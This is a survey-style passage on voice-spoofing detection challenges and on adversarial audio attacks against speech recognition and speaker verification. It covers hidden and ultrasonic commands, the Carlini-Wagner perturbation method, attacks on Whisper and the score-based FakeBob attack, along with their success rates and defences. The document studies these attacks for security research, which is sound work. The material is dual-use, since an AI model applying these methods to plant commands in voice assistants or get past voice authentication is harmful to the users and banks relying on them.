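In another test, they trained an LSTM on the original recordings and trimmed only the test set. The rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. Part of that rise might come from testing the model on audio unlike its training data, but this can't explain the one-number network's result.

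Müller and colleagues accept the content of a silence as a legitimate clue, because real silence contains faint room and microphone noise that a synthesiser may fail to imitate. They object to the use of its length, which is an accident of how people prepared the dataset and which an attacker can change. They propose publishing a trimmed version of the data, or adding recordings until the lengths match.

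### Phone lines, real rooms and deepfakes in 2021

The 2021 organisers supplied no new training data, so teams had to train on the 2019 recordings, which lacked conditions that appeared in the test. For six weeks, teams could submit up to three times a day and see their score on part of the test data. They then had four days to make a single entry on the rest. *ASVspoof 2021* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for the three tasks.

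For logical access, the organisers sent the 2019 test attacks and new genuine speech over internet and ordinary telephone connections, including calls from France to Singapore. The best equal error rate was 1.32%, so telephone transmission degraded detection only modestly.

The physical access task moved from simulated to real rooms, and the lowest error rate was 24.3%. The "genuine" speech also came from a loudspeaker, a high-quality one that stood in for a human talker. Detectors therefore had to separate speech played once from speech that someone had recorded and played again. That may be harder than telling a live speaker from a replay, which is closer to the problem a bank faces.

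The third task, deepfake detection, had no speaker verifier, so the organisers could not calculate the tandem cost and went back to equal error rate. They imagined an attacker who takes a victim's voice from social media and posts invented statements to blackmail or discredit them. They used more than 100 speech generators and compressed the audio with formats such as mp3. The best equal error rate fell from 11.6% to 0.10% during the six weeks of open scoring, but was 15.6% in the final test.

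Yamagishi and colleagues nevertheless called the overall results "extremely encouraging". In a longer analysis, also titled *ASVspoof 2021*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) investigated what had gone wrong. The final test included material from the Voice Conversion Challenges of 2018 and 2020, but the part with open scoring did not. The researchers recalculated the equal error rate for different combinations of genuine and fake recordings.

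| Genuine recordings from | Fakes from | Winning system | RawNet2 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.33% | 6.21% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Voice Conversion Challenges | 0.60% | 3.09% |
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 | all sources | 16.98% | 31.48% |
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2018 | all sources | 23.39% | 34.44% |

The winning system could detect unfamiliar fakes, but it also scored unfamiliar genuine speech as fake. The challenges had always held back some attacks to test generalisation, but each earlier edition had used genuine speech from the same collection for training and testing.

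Silence seems to be part of the explanation. After reports that detectors relied on it, the organisers had added a hidden subset to each task with the non-speech parts removed. The top ten systems did much worse on these subsets, especially against text-to-speech. Liu and colleagues then used the proportion of non-speech in each recording as a detector by itself. It separated the genuine speech of 2019 from all the fakes with an equal error rate of 10.4%, and from the genuine speech of the 2018 conversion challenge with a rate of 11.9%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the entries had partly learned to recognise one dataset's pattern of pauses.

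The hidden subsets did not affect the ranking, so a team that relied on silence was not penalized for it. Liu and colleagues still agreed that the length of a silence should not serve as a cue, and they listed its role among the problems for future editions.

They also reported that later researchers had cut the error on the deepfake task to 2.85% by starting from large models pre-trained on other speech. The challenge rules had forbidden such models so that teams would compete on equal terms. The organisers proposed adding a second category with looser rules.

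### Joint systems in 2022

In all these challenges, teams built only a spoofing detector. Some of the same organisers helped run the Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification challenge (SASV) for Interspeech 2022, where teams had to build a complete system that accepts the right speaker and rejects both other speakers and spoofed speech. The organisers hoped that teams would train the speaker verifier and the spoofing detector together or merge them into one model.

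*Two Methods for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (2022), which describes one entry, explains the challenge's three equal error rates. One compared the right speaker with ordinary impostors, another with spoofed speech, and the main one with both groups at once. Under the main rate, a system gained nothing by catching a fake that it would have rejected as the wrong voice anyway, which fixed one weakness of the earlier scoring. But the main rate left out the tandem metric's explicit attack frequencies and error penalties.

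Twenty-three teams took part. The main measure was an equal error rate, which was 23.83% for a conventional verifier with no protection against spoofing and 0.13% for the best entry. The organisers, Jung, Tak and colleagues (2022), called the results "a testament to the reliability of today's state-of-the-art approaches" in *SASV 2022*.

The test data do not support such a broad claim, because they were the 2019 logical access recordings, which had been public for years and still contained the uneven silences. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2022), who reached 0.21%, report in *The DKU-OPPO System for the 2022 Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification Challenge* that existing detectors performed much worse on VoxCeleb2, a collection of speech from online videos. They also optimised a detector and a verifier separately and ran one after the other, whereas the organisers had hoped for a merged model.

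### Public figures on the internet

*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (Müller, Czempin and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the silence study, tested detectors on fakes that people had posted online. To build its dataset, In-the-Wild, the team collected 17.2 hours of fake speech imitating 58 politicians and celebrities. They cut it from 219 video and audio files whose makers had labelled them as deepfakes, such as one of Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*. They added about 20.7 hours of real speech by the same people, trying to match the style, emotion and background noise.

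The researchers rebuilt twelve published detector designs, trained them on the 2019 logical access data and tested them on both datasets. RawGAT-ST had the lowest equal error rate on the ASVspoof test, 1.2%, but its rate on In-the-Wild was 37.2%. The lowest In-the-Wild rate was 33.9%, for a version of RawNet2. For detectors that received whole recordings, the average rate rose from 9.9% on the ASVspoof test to 60.1% on In-the-Wild. Many detectors did worse than guessing on In-the-Wild and tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real speech.

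Training RawNet2 on the rest of the 2019 data as well left its error rate at about 33%. Müller and colleagues suggest that researchers may have tailored their detectors too closely to ASVspoof.

The speakers, microphones, compression and generators all changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which change made the detectors less accurate. The 2021 deepfake results suggest that unfamiliar genuine speech could account for much of the drop. Most of the fakes were also jokes, and someone trying to deceive people might take more care. For a platform or newsroom considering one of these detectors, though, the error rate matters more than its cause.

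Liu and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their own data, noting that ASVspoof had relied on English sentences read aloud and calling for more languages, speaking styles and recording environments, as well as real social media audio. In-the-Wild has meanwhile become a standard test. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) uses it as a "realistic proxy for deployment conditions", even though its recordings date from 2022 or earlier.

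### Protecting listeners

ASVspoof began as a way to protect banks' voice checks. By 2021 its organisers were also worried about disinformation and damage to reputations, where the fake is meant to fool people rather than a voice check. Voice-cloning fraud against employees and relatives belongs with these cases.

The change brought back the old problem with equal error rate, which gives a clumsy fake as much weight as a convincing one. Liu and colleagues point out that a deepfake also has to fool a human listener. They suggest combining a detector's scores with ratings of how natural a fake sounds or how closely it resembles the victim. In the tandem formula, the share of fakes that listeners believe would replace V_spoof. They did not try this in the 2021 challenge.

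Listeners also face partly faked recordings, which matter less to a bank. Changing one word can turn "I won the election" into "I lost the election" while leaving nearly all of the recording genuine. Researchers led by the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched the Audio Deep Synthesis Detection challenge (ADD) in 2022, with one track for these partial fakes. *ADD 2022* (Yi, Fu and colleagues, 2022) also describes a track for low-quality fakes, with background noise and other disturbances that the ASVspoof tasks for synthetic speech had left out.

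ADD's speech was in Mandarin, so it complemented the English ASVspoof data. But *Open Challenges in Synthetic Speech Detection* (2022) criticises the organisers for not revealing which generators they used and for not allowing others to redistribute the data. Both make it hard to work out why a detector fails. The second edition, in 2023, asked teams to find the altered stretch within a recording. According to *Manipulated Regions Localization For Partially Deepfake Audio* (2025), no earlier competition had focused on this. Other groups have since widened the scope, and *AT-ADD* (2026) describes a planned challenge on detecting deepfakes in all types of audio.

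ADD 2022 also included an "audio fake game", with one task for generating fakes and one for detecting them. This was closer to a contest with a real opponent than any earlier ASVspoof edition. The ASVspoof organisers knew that the attackers in their challenge were unrealistically passive. Nautsch and colleagues called its view of attacks "arguably naive". Liu and colleagues noted that published adversarial attacks had mostly targeted the verifier, and wrote that future editions should include attacks on both the verifier and the detector. The next edition, ASVspoof 5, included adversarial attacks.

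## Hidden voice commands and adversarial examples against speech recognition

The spoofing challenges were late to include adversarial attacks, which security and machine learning researchers had been developing since about 2015, mostly against speech recognition. Voice assistants were an obvious target because they acted on instructions from any voice within range, even one on television. In January 2017, a news presenter quoted a child who had ordered a doll's house through Amazon's Alexa, and the broadcast reportedly set off orders from viewers' devices.

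### Commands that people do not notice

Anyone in the room could hear that broadcast. Between 2015 and 2017, security researchers looked for ways to give an assistant commands that people would not recognise or could not hear. Abdullah and colleagues tabulate the main results in their survey.

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) and *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) distorted spoken commands until people would take them for noise. The attacks work because a feature extractor keeps only part of the signal, so a sound that is nothing like speech to a person can have almost the same features as a spoken command. The 2015 attack worked from 30 centimetres away. The 2016 black-box attack worked from half a metre and took 32 hours to prepare.

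*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) hid voice commands in ultrasound, which lies above the 20 kilohertz limit of human hearing. Microphones respond to some of these frequencies, and the recording process shifts them down into the range of speech. The attack worked on nine systems from up to 1.5 metres away. Software can't simply filter it out because it exploits the microphone itself. *Light Commands* (2020) replaced the sound with a laser aimed at the microphone and worked from 110 metres.

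All of these attacks create a new signal. An attacker might prefer to alter an existing recording, such as a song, so that listeners hear nothing unusual. In *Houdini* (2017), Cissé, Adi, Neverova and Keshet used optimisation to do this, but they could only change a transcript into a phrase that sounded similar. They wrote that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" for speech recognition than for computer vision.

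### Any recording, any phrase

A year later, Carlini and Wagner (2018) of the University of California, Berkeley, removed that restriction in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recognition model.

Let x be the original recording, t the phrase the attacker wants and T the model's transcript. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of small changes to the samples of the sound wave, that solves this problem:

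minimise D(δ) such that T(x + δ) = t

where D(δ) = 20 × log10(peak of δ ÷ peak of x)

D is the distortion in decibels. It is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the recording, and each 20-decibel decrease in D divides the perturbation's amplitude by ten.

Optimisation programs improve a solution by small steps, and a transcript is a poor guide for them because most small changes to the audio leave it exactly as it was. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition on the transcript with a loss, a number that falls as the model gives the target phrase a higher probability:

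minimise |δ|² + c × loss(x + δ, t) such that D(δ) ≤ τ

Here |δ|² is the perturbation's total energy, c sets the balance between keeping it quiet and making the model output the phrase, and τ limits the perturbation's loudness. The program starts with a high limit and adjusts the perturbation until the model outputs t. It then lowers the limit and repeats this until it can no longer find a solution.

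### Why speech is harder than images

An image classifier gives one probability for each label, so an attacker can see directly how close "panda" is to becoming "dog". DeepSpeech instead gives a probability for every character 50 times a second, and the number of possible phrases grows exponentially with length. Many different strings of characters also lead to the same phrase. The decoder merges repeated letters and then removes blanks, so "oop-en" and "opee-n" both become "open". To get the probability of a phrase, one has to add up the probabilities of all the strings that reduce to it:

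P(t) = sum over all such strings s of [P(s₁ in frame 1) × P(s₂ in frame 2) × …]

loss = −log P(t)

Engineers already used this loss to train speech recognition models and had an efficient way to compute it. The attack keeps the model fixed and changes the recording, instead of changing the model to fit fixed recordings as training does.

The path from input to loss is also less direct in speech recognition than in most image models. The audio first passes through a hand-designed feature extractor and then through recurrent layers, where each frame's result depends on earlier frames. The attacker has to adjust the whole recording at once. With images, a single gradient-based step is often enough to fool the model. When Carlini and Wagner tried this on DeepSpeech, the loss fell at first but levelled off long before reaching the target phrase. Single steps could garble a transcript but could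 not produce a chosen one, and the full attack took up to 5,000 steps.

### What Carlini and Wagner tested

They took the first 100 test recordings in Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech, and chose ten wrong phrases at random as targets for each. An attack counted as a success only if the transcript matched the target phrase exactly. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 decibels, meaning the perturbation's peak was about 3% of the original recording's. In 95% of cases, the distortion fell between −15 and −45 decibels, or roughly 18% and 0.6% of the original's peak.

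Each extra character in the target phrase added about 0.1 decibels of distortion. Longer recordings were easier to attack, probably because they contain more sounds that the program can keep or suppress. Making one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when the card made ten at once.

The researchers also tried other starting points and targets.

| Task | Mean distortion | Perturbation's peak, as a share of the original's |
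|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen phrase | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, with a refined loss and a simpler decoder | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Classical music to a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters a second, the model's maximum | −18 dB | 13% |
| Speech to an empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

Hiding speech from the model was much easier than making it produce a particular phrase, so these attacks are more useful for evading surveillance than for unlocking a door with a voice command.

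The attack needed full access to the model, and Carlini and Wagner tested it on only one. They fed the audio to the model as a file, and the attack stopped working when they played the audio through a loudspeaker and recorded it again. They acknowledged that this made it a limited threat in practice. Even a little random noise could remove the effect. They could make an example survive such noise by allowing about 10 decibels more distortion, which is roughly three times the perturbation's original amplitude, or survive MP3 compression by allowing about 15 decibels more, which is roughly six times the original.

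### Harder to hear

Carlini and Wagner describe their perturbations as nearly inaudible, but *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger, 2022) says that listeners could hear the noise in many cases. Part of the problem is that Carlini and Wagner measured a perturbation by its largest change to any one sample, a method borrowed from work on images. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ear responds instead to a sound's energy. A loud sound can also mask a quieter one, so the same perturbation may be obvious during a pause and inaudible during a vowel.

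Later attacks used masking, in which one sound covers another. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of human hearing to shape perturbations against Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) started with the Carlini and Wagner attack, then used such a model to move the noise to where the original sound would cover it.

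Markert and colleagues ran both the original attack and Qin's version against English and German DeepSpeech models. In four experiments, each with 40 attack scenarios, both versions succeeded at least 95% of the time. The German model was generally easier to fool with the original attack, but neither model was consistently easier to fool when the noise had to be hidden. The German model was trained on far less speech and made nearly twice as many errors on normal recordings, so the difference may have little to do with the language.

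### Through the air

Researchers usually simulate a room's effects while computing the attack, to help the perturbation still work when played aloud. They use room impulse responses, which are measurements of how a particular room changes a sound between its source and a microphone. A perturbation that works across many simulated rooms is more likely to work in a real one.

In their survey, Abdullah and colleagues list several attacks that had worked over the air by 2020. Yakura and Sakuma's attack took 18 hours to compute and worked from half a metre. *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) hid commands in music and worked from 1.5 metres. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) worked on commercial products from up to two metres without access to their internals, but needed about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours. Overall, the survey found that attacks using audio that sounds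 clean to people had seen limited success over the air. Most needed full knowledge of the model, and background noise could defeat them.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, add that researchers had mostly tested in quiet, stable rooms. The usual simulations might not carry over to a car or a street.

Attackers still usually have to make a perturbation louder to make it robust to playback, which makes it harder to hide. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, writes that people can typically hear attacks that work over the air, and explores ways to make them less noticeable.

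Some researchers want to use these perturbations to protect people. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes a method for keeping speech private from commercial transcription services. The researchers optimised the perturbation over 615 measured room responses to prepare it for playback. A speaker who wants privacy has an easier task than someone sending hidden commands, because any wrong transcript may do and the noise doesn't have to go unnoticed.

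### Do attacks transfer between models?

Carlini and Wagner left open whether a perturbation computed on one speech recognition model would also work on another, as often happens with images.

Abdullah and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for one model also work on another, under conditions that should have favoured the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting values. They then used Carlini and Wagner's method to make 17,243 adversarial examples from 98 recordings, with 11 target phrases such as "open the door". None produced its target phrase on another copy, even among that copy's ten most likely transcripts.

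The researchers trained another set of copies with the same seed, and again nothing transferred. They attribute this to small random differences that graphics processors introduce during training. They also suspected that the method was at fault, because it stops as soon as the phrase appears and leaves no margin for a slightly different model. So they made about 240,000 examples with another optimisation method that continues past this point, but none of those transferred either.

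Attacks did transfer when the target was much easier. When the target was the model's second choice of transcript, 6.5% of the quieter examples and 40% of the louder ones transferred. Attacks that exploited the feature extractor transferred better still. One that sounded like noise had worked on 12 systems, which makes sense because different models often process audio in similar ways before it reaches the neural network.

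The survey concludes that adversarial examples transfer poorly because of "some inherent property" of speech recognition. This conclusion is too strong for an experiment on a single model design, and other researchers soon challenged it.

### Louder attacks and shared training

Chen and colleagues began with the same attack on DeepSpeech but made the perturbations robust to noise. They used two-second song clips and ten target phrases. Examples for five of the phrases also worked on other models, including Microsoft's commercial service. Of the 92 examples for "Turn off the light", 87 worked on Microsoft's API.

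They counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in Microsoft's five most likely transcripts or DeepSpeech's ten. This loose rule can't explain the whole disagreement, because Abdullah and colleagues had also checked the top ten and found nothing. Loudness may matter more, since the perturbations were only about 4 to 12 decibels quieter than the music and so may have contained something closer to real speech. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier attacks failed because the target phrase was too weakly present in the sound. But even their louder examples didn't transfer reliably between closely related models. All 92 recordings of "turn off the light" failed on two later versions of DeepSpeech.

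Self-supervised pretraining, now used in many speech recognition models, made more difference. A model first learns from large amounts of speech without transcripts, then from a smaller amount with them. To study the effect, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, computed perturbations for 85 recordings on two such models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, and used a third to decide when to stop. They then tested the perturbations, which had about a thousandth of the energy of the speech, on 12 other models.

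| Target models | Number of models | Score for matching the chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on the same type of data | 6 | 50% to 81% |
| Pretrained on other or additional data | 2 | about 20% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6% to 8% |

These scores count partial matches, so they can't be compared directly with Carlini and Wagner's 100% for exact matches. A score of 81% means the transcripts had a word error rate of 19% against the attacker's phrases. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text, so it can exceed 100% if there are enough extra words.

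To test whether pretraining was responsible, Olivier and colleagues trained versions of Wav2Vec2 without it. Perturbations computed on well-trained, pretrained models partly transferred to other pretrained models but hardly at all to the versions without pretraining. They attribute this to pretraining leading different models to rely on similar features of the sound. If so, the survey's finding was accurate for the models of its time but did not describe a permanent property of speech recognition.

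### Whisper

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a set of speech recognition models trained on up to about 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. The models handled noise and unfamiliar recordings unusually well. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether the models also resisted attacks. They had full access to the models and supplied the audio as files.

White noise as loud as the speech raised the largest model's word error rate from 1.6% to 32.6%, while an adversarial perturbation with a ten-thousandth of the speech's energy raised it to 34.1%. The researchers also tried to make each model transcribe 17 ordinary recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Depending on the model, between 9 and all 17 attempts succeeded. The sample is small, but it shows that a large and varied training set does not by itself stop targeted attacks.

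Whisper's multilingual models identify the language before transcribing, which gives attackers another target. A perturbation that made one of these models mistake Armenian or Lithuanian for another language raised its word error rate above 100%.

As a defence, Olivier and Raj added random noise to the input to drown out the perturbation. For one of the smaller models, this cut the error rate under attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but nearly tripled it on normal speech, from 3.4% to 9.6%. Few users would accept that loss of accuracy to guard against an attack they may never encounter.

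*Muting Whisper* (2024) describes an attack that is easier to use. The attack uses a single precomputed sound, 0.64 seconds long, that imitates the internal marker Whisper uses to end a transcript. Placed before almost any speech, the sound makes the model transcribe nothing. The attacker does not have to compute a new sound for each recording, but the sound works only on Whisper.

### Attacks and defences in 2026

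Much of the recent work is on untargeted attacks, which only have to make the transcript wrong. An untargeted attack can get hateful speech past a platform's automatic filter, an example Olivier and Raj give, but it can't give a voice assistant a specific command.

In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have overestimated how well defences work by testing them only against noise added to the sound wave. Their attack alters an internal representation of the speech and then regenerates the audio with a vocoder. The table gives English word error rates for attacks computed on an undefended copy of Whisper-small, one of the smaller models. Adversarial training means training the model on attacked recordings with the correct transcripts, while AudioPure cleans the audio before the model transcribes it.

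| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 6.17% |
| Standard added noise | 61.06% | 8.69% | 8.38% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52% | 6.11% | 6.80% |
| Liao and colleagues | 75.43% | 71.26% | 70.86% |

Abdullah and colleagues argued in 2020 that adversarial training would not protect speech systems well and could reduce their accuracy. Here it lowered accuracy on normal speech by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the older attacks, although nobody had adapted those attacks to the defence. It did almost nothing against the new attack. The same audio also caused error rates of 53% on a large Whisper model and about 40% on two models of a different design. However, the attack's limit applies to the internal representation, so it does not directly control how different the audio sounds to a listener.

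Xie and colleagues studied live speech, where an attacker has to produce the noise before hearing the words it will cover. Their program transcribes the first few seconds, uses a language model to predict what comes next, and computes noise to cover the predicted words. It raised the word error rate of a Wav2Vec2 model from about 2% to 35.6%, roughly three times the effect of the best earlier live attack. Generating three seconds of noise took 0.6 seconds on average.

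Fine-tuning, in which a company trains a public model further on its own recordings, may leave the new model close enough to the old one for attacks to transfer. CommanderSong's examples had transferred from Kaldi to a product from the Chinese company iFlytek, and in their 2020 survey Abdullah and colleagues guessed that the product was a fine-tuned version of the same model. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested the idea on four public models fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Perturbations computed only on the public versions raised the average word error rate of the fine-tuned ones from 16.4% to 92.6%. The attacks still transferred after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

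Keeping a fine-tuned model secret therefore offers a company little protection if attackers can guess which public model it came from. Nafez and colleagues propose a defence that, among other measures, trains the private model on attacks against the public one. It brings the average down to 27.8% for attackers who use only the public model. An early version gave limited protection against attackers who know the method and train a similarly defended copy, so the researchers added a component designed for that case.

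### Who did this work

The places where researchers published the early attacks support the view that this line of work came from outside speech research.

| Work | Year | Venue | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine Noodles | 2015 | WOOT, a USENIX workshop | Security |
| Hidden Voice Commands | 2016 | USENIX Security | Security |
| DolphinAttack | 2017 | CCS | Security |
| Houdini | 2017 | NeurIPS (then called NIPS) | Machine learning |
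| Carlini and Wagner | 2018 | IEEE S&P workshops | Security |
| CommanderSong | 2018 | USENIX Security | Security |
| Schönherr and colleagues | 2019 | NDSS | Security |
| Devil's Whisper | 2020 | USENIX Security | Security |
| Abdullah and colleagues (survey) | 2021 | IEEE S&P | Security |

Of the 17 papers in the survey's table of attacks, only one appeared at a speech or signal processing conference, and it was about speaker verification. But security researchers wrote the survey for a security conference, and they left out at least two attacks on speech recognition from Interspeech 2019. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues presented a single perturbation that works on many recordings, and Khare, Aralikatte and Mani presented a black-box attack based on evolutionary search.

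The division between venues never fully separated the researchers, even at the start. Three of Houdini's four authors, Cissé, Adi and Keshet, also wrote the speaker verification paper, which they presented with Felix Kreuk at ICASSP in 2018.

By 2022 the work had become more of a mix of security and speech research. Olivier and Raj ran their attacks on Whisper with SpeechBrain, a speech research toolkit, and reported word error rates on a standard speech dataset. They asked "the speech modeling community" to add defences before using these models where security matters.

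## How speaker verification researchers took up adversarial attacks

The organisers of the spoofing challenges took most of their attacks from speech technology built for other purposes. Das, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification*, call such attacks "non-proactive". Developers of text-to-speech and voice conversion want their speech to sound natural and resemble the target speaker, but they don't set out to fool a verifier. In an adversarial attack, by contrast, the attacker shapes the audio using knowledge of the target system or a similar one.

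The artificial signals of 2012 already met part of this definition, since researchers had optimised them against a verifier. According to Das and colleagues, the main difference is that listeners are not supposed to notice an adversarial example. Tomi Kinnunen, who co-wrote the overview, had helped organise the 2013 session and the ASVspoof challenges. He and his three co-authors also ran a special session on the attacker's perspective at Interspeech 2020.

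The two kinds of attack have become more similar, because modern speech generators represent a target's voice with embeddings much like those inside a verifier. Knowing the target system doesn't always help an attacker much, though. In one study, training a voice converter with a verifier's scores as feedback raised the equal error rate only from 29.25% to 30.73%. In another, human mimics used a verifier to find the well-known speakers they most resembled, but imitating those speakers did not improve their scores.

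### One voice for people, another for the verifier

*Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples* (Kreuk, Adi and colleagues, 2018) brought adversarial examples to speaker verification and distinguished their aim from that of spoofing. A spoofed recording should sound like the person being impersonated, whereas an adversarial recording should still sound like the original speaker to a human listener, even though the verifier accepts it as the person being impersonated.

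Researchers altered the acoustic features of each recording with a single gradient step and rebuilt the audio from the result. On YOHO, a collection of about 16 hours of speech, this raised one verifier's false acceptance rate from 4.88% to 94.63%. They then tested examples computed on one model against another. The false acceptance rate rose from 12% to 46% when the second model had different training data, and from 16% to 46% when it used different features.

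Eight listeners compared 50 pairs of original and altered recordings and matched them correctly 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the researchers had also rebuilt the originals from their features, so the test could not reveal damage the rebuilding did to both. The verifiers were also weak, with accuracies below 90% before any attack.

### Would an attacker with full access bother?

Das and colleagues doubted that white-box attacks were realistic. They asked whether someone with full access to a system would need forged speech. An intruder in a bank's computers, for example, could change the verifier's decision directly.

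Machine learning researchers usually defend white-box tests on the grounds that they measure the worst case, and NIST gives the same justification. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) assumed full knowledge when they attacked defences for image models, but noted that attackers can often succeed with less. The transfer results of Kreuk and colleagues also suggest that attackers may not need full knowledge, since they could compute the adversarial audio on a substitute model.

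An attacker can know how a system works without controlling it. If a bank used an open-source verifier, a fraudster could study a copy at home but would still have to get audio past the bank's own installation.

Das and colleagues are right that white-box success rates are a poor guide to how often fraudsters will succeed. White-box tests are more useful for judging defences, because a defence that fails against an informed attacker may protect the system only while its design stays secret. Passing such a test is less conclusive, since a stronger attack might still succeed.

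### The 2019 attack on spoofing detectors

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, applied the same methods to spoofing detectors. They built three models based on two designs from the ASVspoof 2019 challenge. One of the designs had been the best single-model entry for synthetic and converted speech. The table gives equal error rates under a white-box attack that improves the perturbation over several steps. The largest perturbation limit was 50 times the smallest.

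| Detector | No attack | Smallest limit | Middle limit | Largest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN-big | 3.9% | 6.3% | 54.4% | 93.1% |
| LCNN-small | 6.2% | 17.4% | 73.6% | 89.8% |
| SENet12 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 62.7% | 87.2% |

At the largest limit, the detectors almost always rated the fakes as more genuine than the real speech. Five listeners compared 50 pairs of original and altered recordings at this limit and were right 48.4% of the time, no better than guessing. The overview by Das and colleagues makes the study's attacks look much weaker because it lists only a rise from 3.87% to 4.69%, which comes from a simpler, single-step attack at the smallest limit.

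The highest figures may exaggerate the danger to a bank. Liu and colleagues made adversarial examples from the challenge's test set but do not say whether they altered only the fakes. If they also made genuine recordings look fake, the figures partly reflect an attack that a fraudster usually can't carry out on other customers' calls.

The attacks also transferred between all three models. Those computed on the largest model were the most effective, and transfer was easier between similar designs. In early work on speech recognition, by contrast, Carlini and Wagner's attack did not transfer even between near-identical models. A spoofing detector is probably easier to attack because it has only two possible answers, while a speech recognizer must be made to output a particular sentence. The three detectors also shared training data and acoustic features, so the experiment did not test transfer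 to an unfamiliar product.

Liu and colleagues attacked the detectors alone. In 2020 Das and colleagues knew of no adversarial study of a verifier and a detector working together, as a bank would want. They also found that studies differed too much in data and metrics to compare, and called for a common protocol and corpus. ASVspoof 5 later included the adversarial attacks Malafide and Malacopula.

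### FakeBob

Meanwhile, security researchers worked on attacks that needed less access. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2019) presented FakeBob, an attack that needs only the scores a system returns. It submits many slightly different versions of a recording and uses the scores to estimate which changes help. It also has to estimate the system's acceptance threshold, which image classifiers and speech recognition models don't have.

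The FakeBob attack succeeded in about 99% of attempts on open-source systems. The researchers had set those systems to accept roughly 10% of ordinary impostors, but they reported similar results at other thresholds. All attempts also succeeded on a commercial product from the Chinese company Talentedsoft, which accepted only 0.15% of ordinary impostors. Those attempts took 2,500 queries on average.

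Microsoft's Azure service did not return scores, so Chen and colleagues computed the attack on an open-source system and hoped it would work on Azure too. The attack succeeded with 26% of the recordings against Azure's speaker identification, which picks the speaker from an enrolled group or rejects the voice. The added noise had about a fifth of the energy of the speech. They also tried 200 recordings against Azure's speaker verification, which rejected 190 as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten. They report a 10% attack success rate, which counts only those ten recordings. The rate across all 200 attempts was 0.5%.

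The attack also worked through a loudspeaker. Against an open-source identification system, it succeeded every time at one metre, 70% of the time at two metres and 10% at eight. But in an online listening test, participants heard noise in these stronger recordings 84.8% of the time, compared with 10.7% for normal recordings.

The 2022 survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* calls FakeBob the most comprehensive work of its kind but says it is too slow for wide use, because each recording took several minutes to compute. The number of queries may be a bigger obstacle, since a bank that locks an account after a few failed attempts would stop the attack early. Chen and colleagues suggest spacing the queries out, but only to avoid burdening the server, and this would not prevent a lockout based on failed attempts.

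Adversarial audio played through a loudspeaker is also a replay, so a spoofing detector might catch it. For this reason, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, expected replay detectors to reject earlier attacks easily. In their version, the attacker speaks live while a separate source plays only the perturbation. Speaking live also lets the attacker read out a new text each time if the system asks for one. Defences against spoofing and adversarial examples can therefore support each other, but an attacker can plan around both.

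### Adversarial training and smoothing

The first defences came from image research. One of them, adversarial training, uses attacked recordings as training data. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, x for a recording, y for its correct label and δ for a perturbation within some limit. The developer looks for the θ that minimises

average over recordings of [largest value of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ]

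The part in brackets is the problem the attacker tries to solve, and the minimisation around it is ordinary training. Nobody can find the worst perturbation exactly, so developers approximate it with a known attack. The model may then learn to resist that attack but remain vulnerable to others.

Das and colleagues describe an early test of an adversarial attack on speaker verification, from Interspeech 2019. The attack raised a verifier's equal error rate from 4.87% to 11.89%, and retraining with a related method lowered it to 8.31%.

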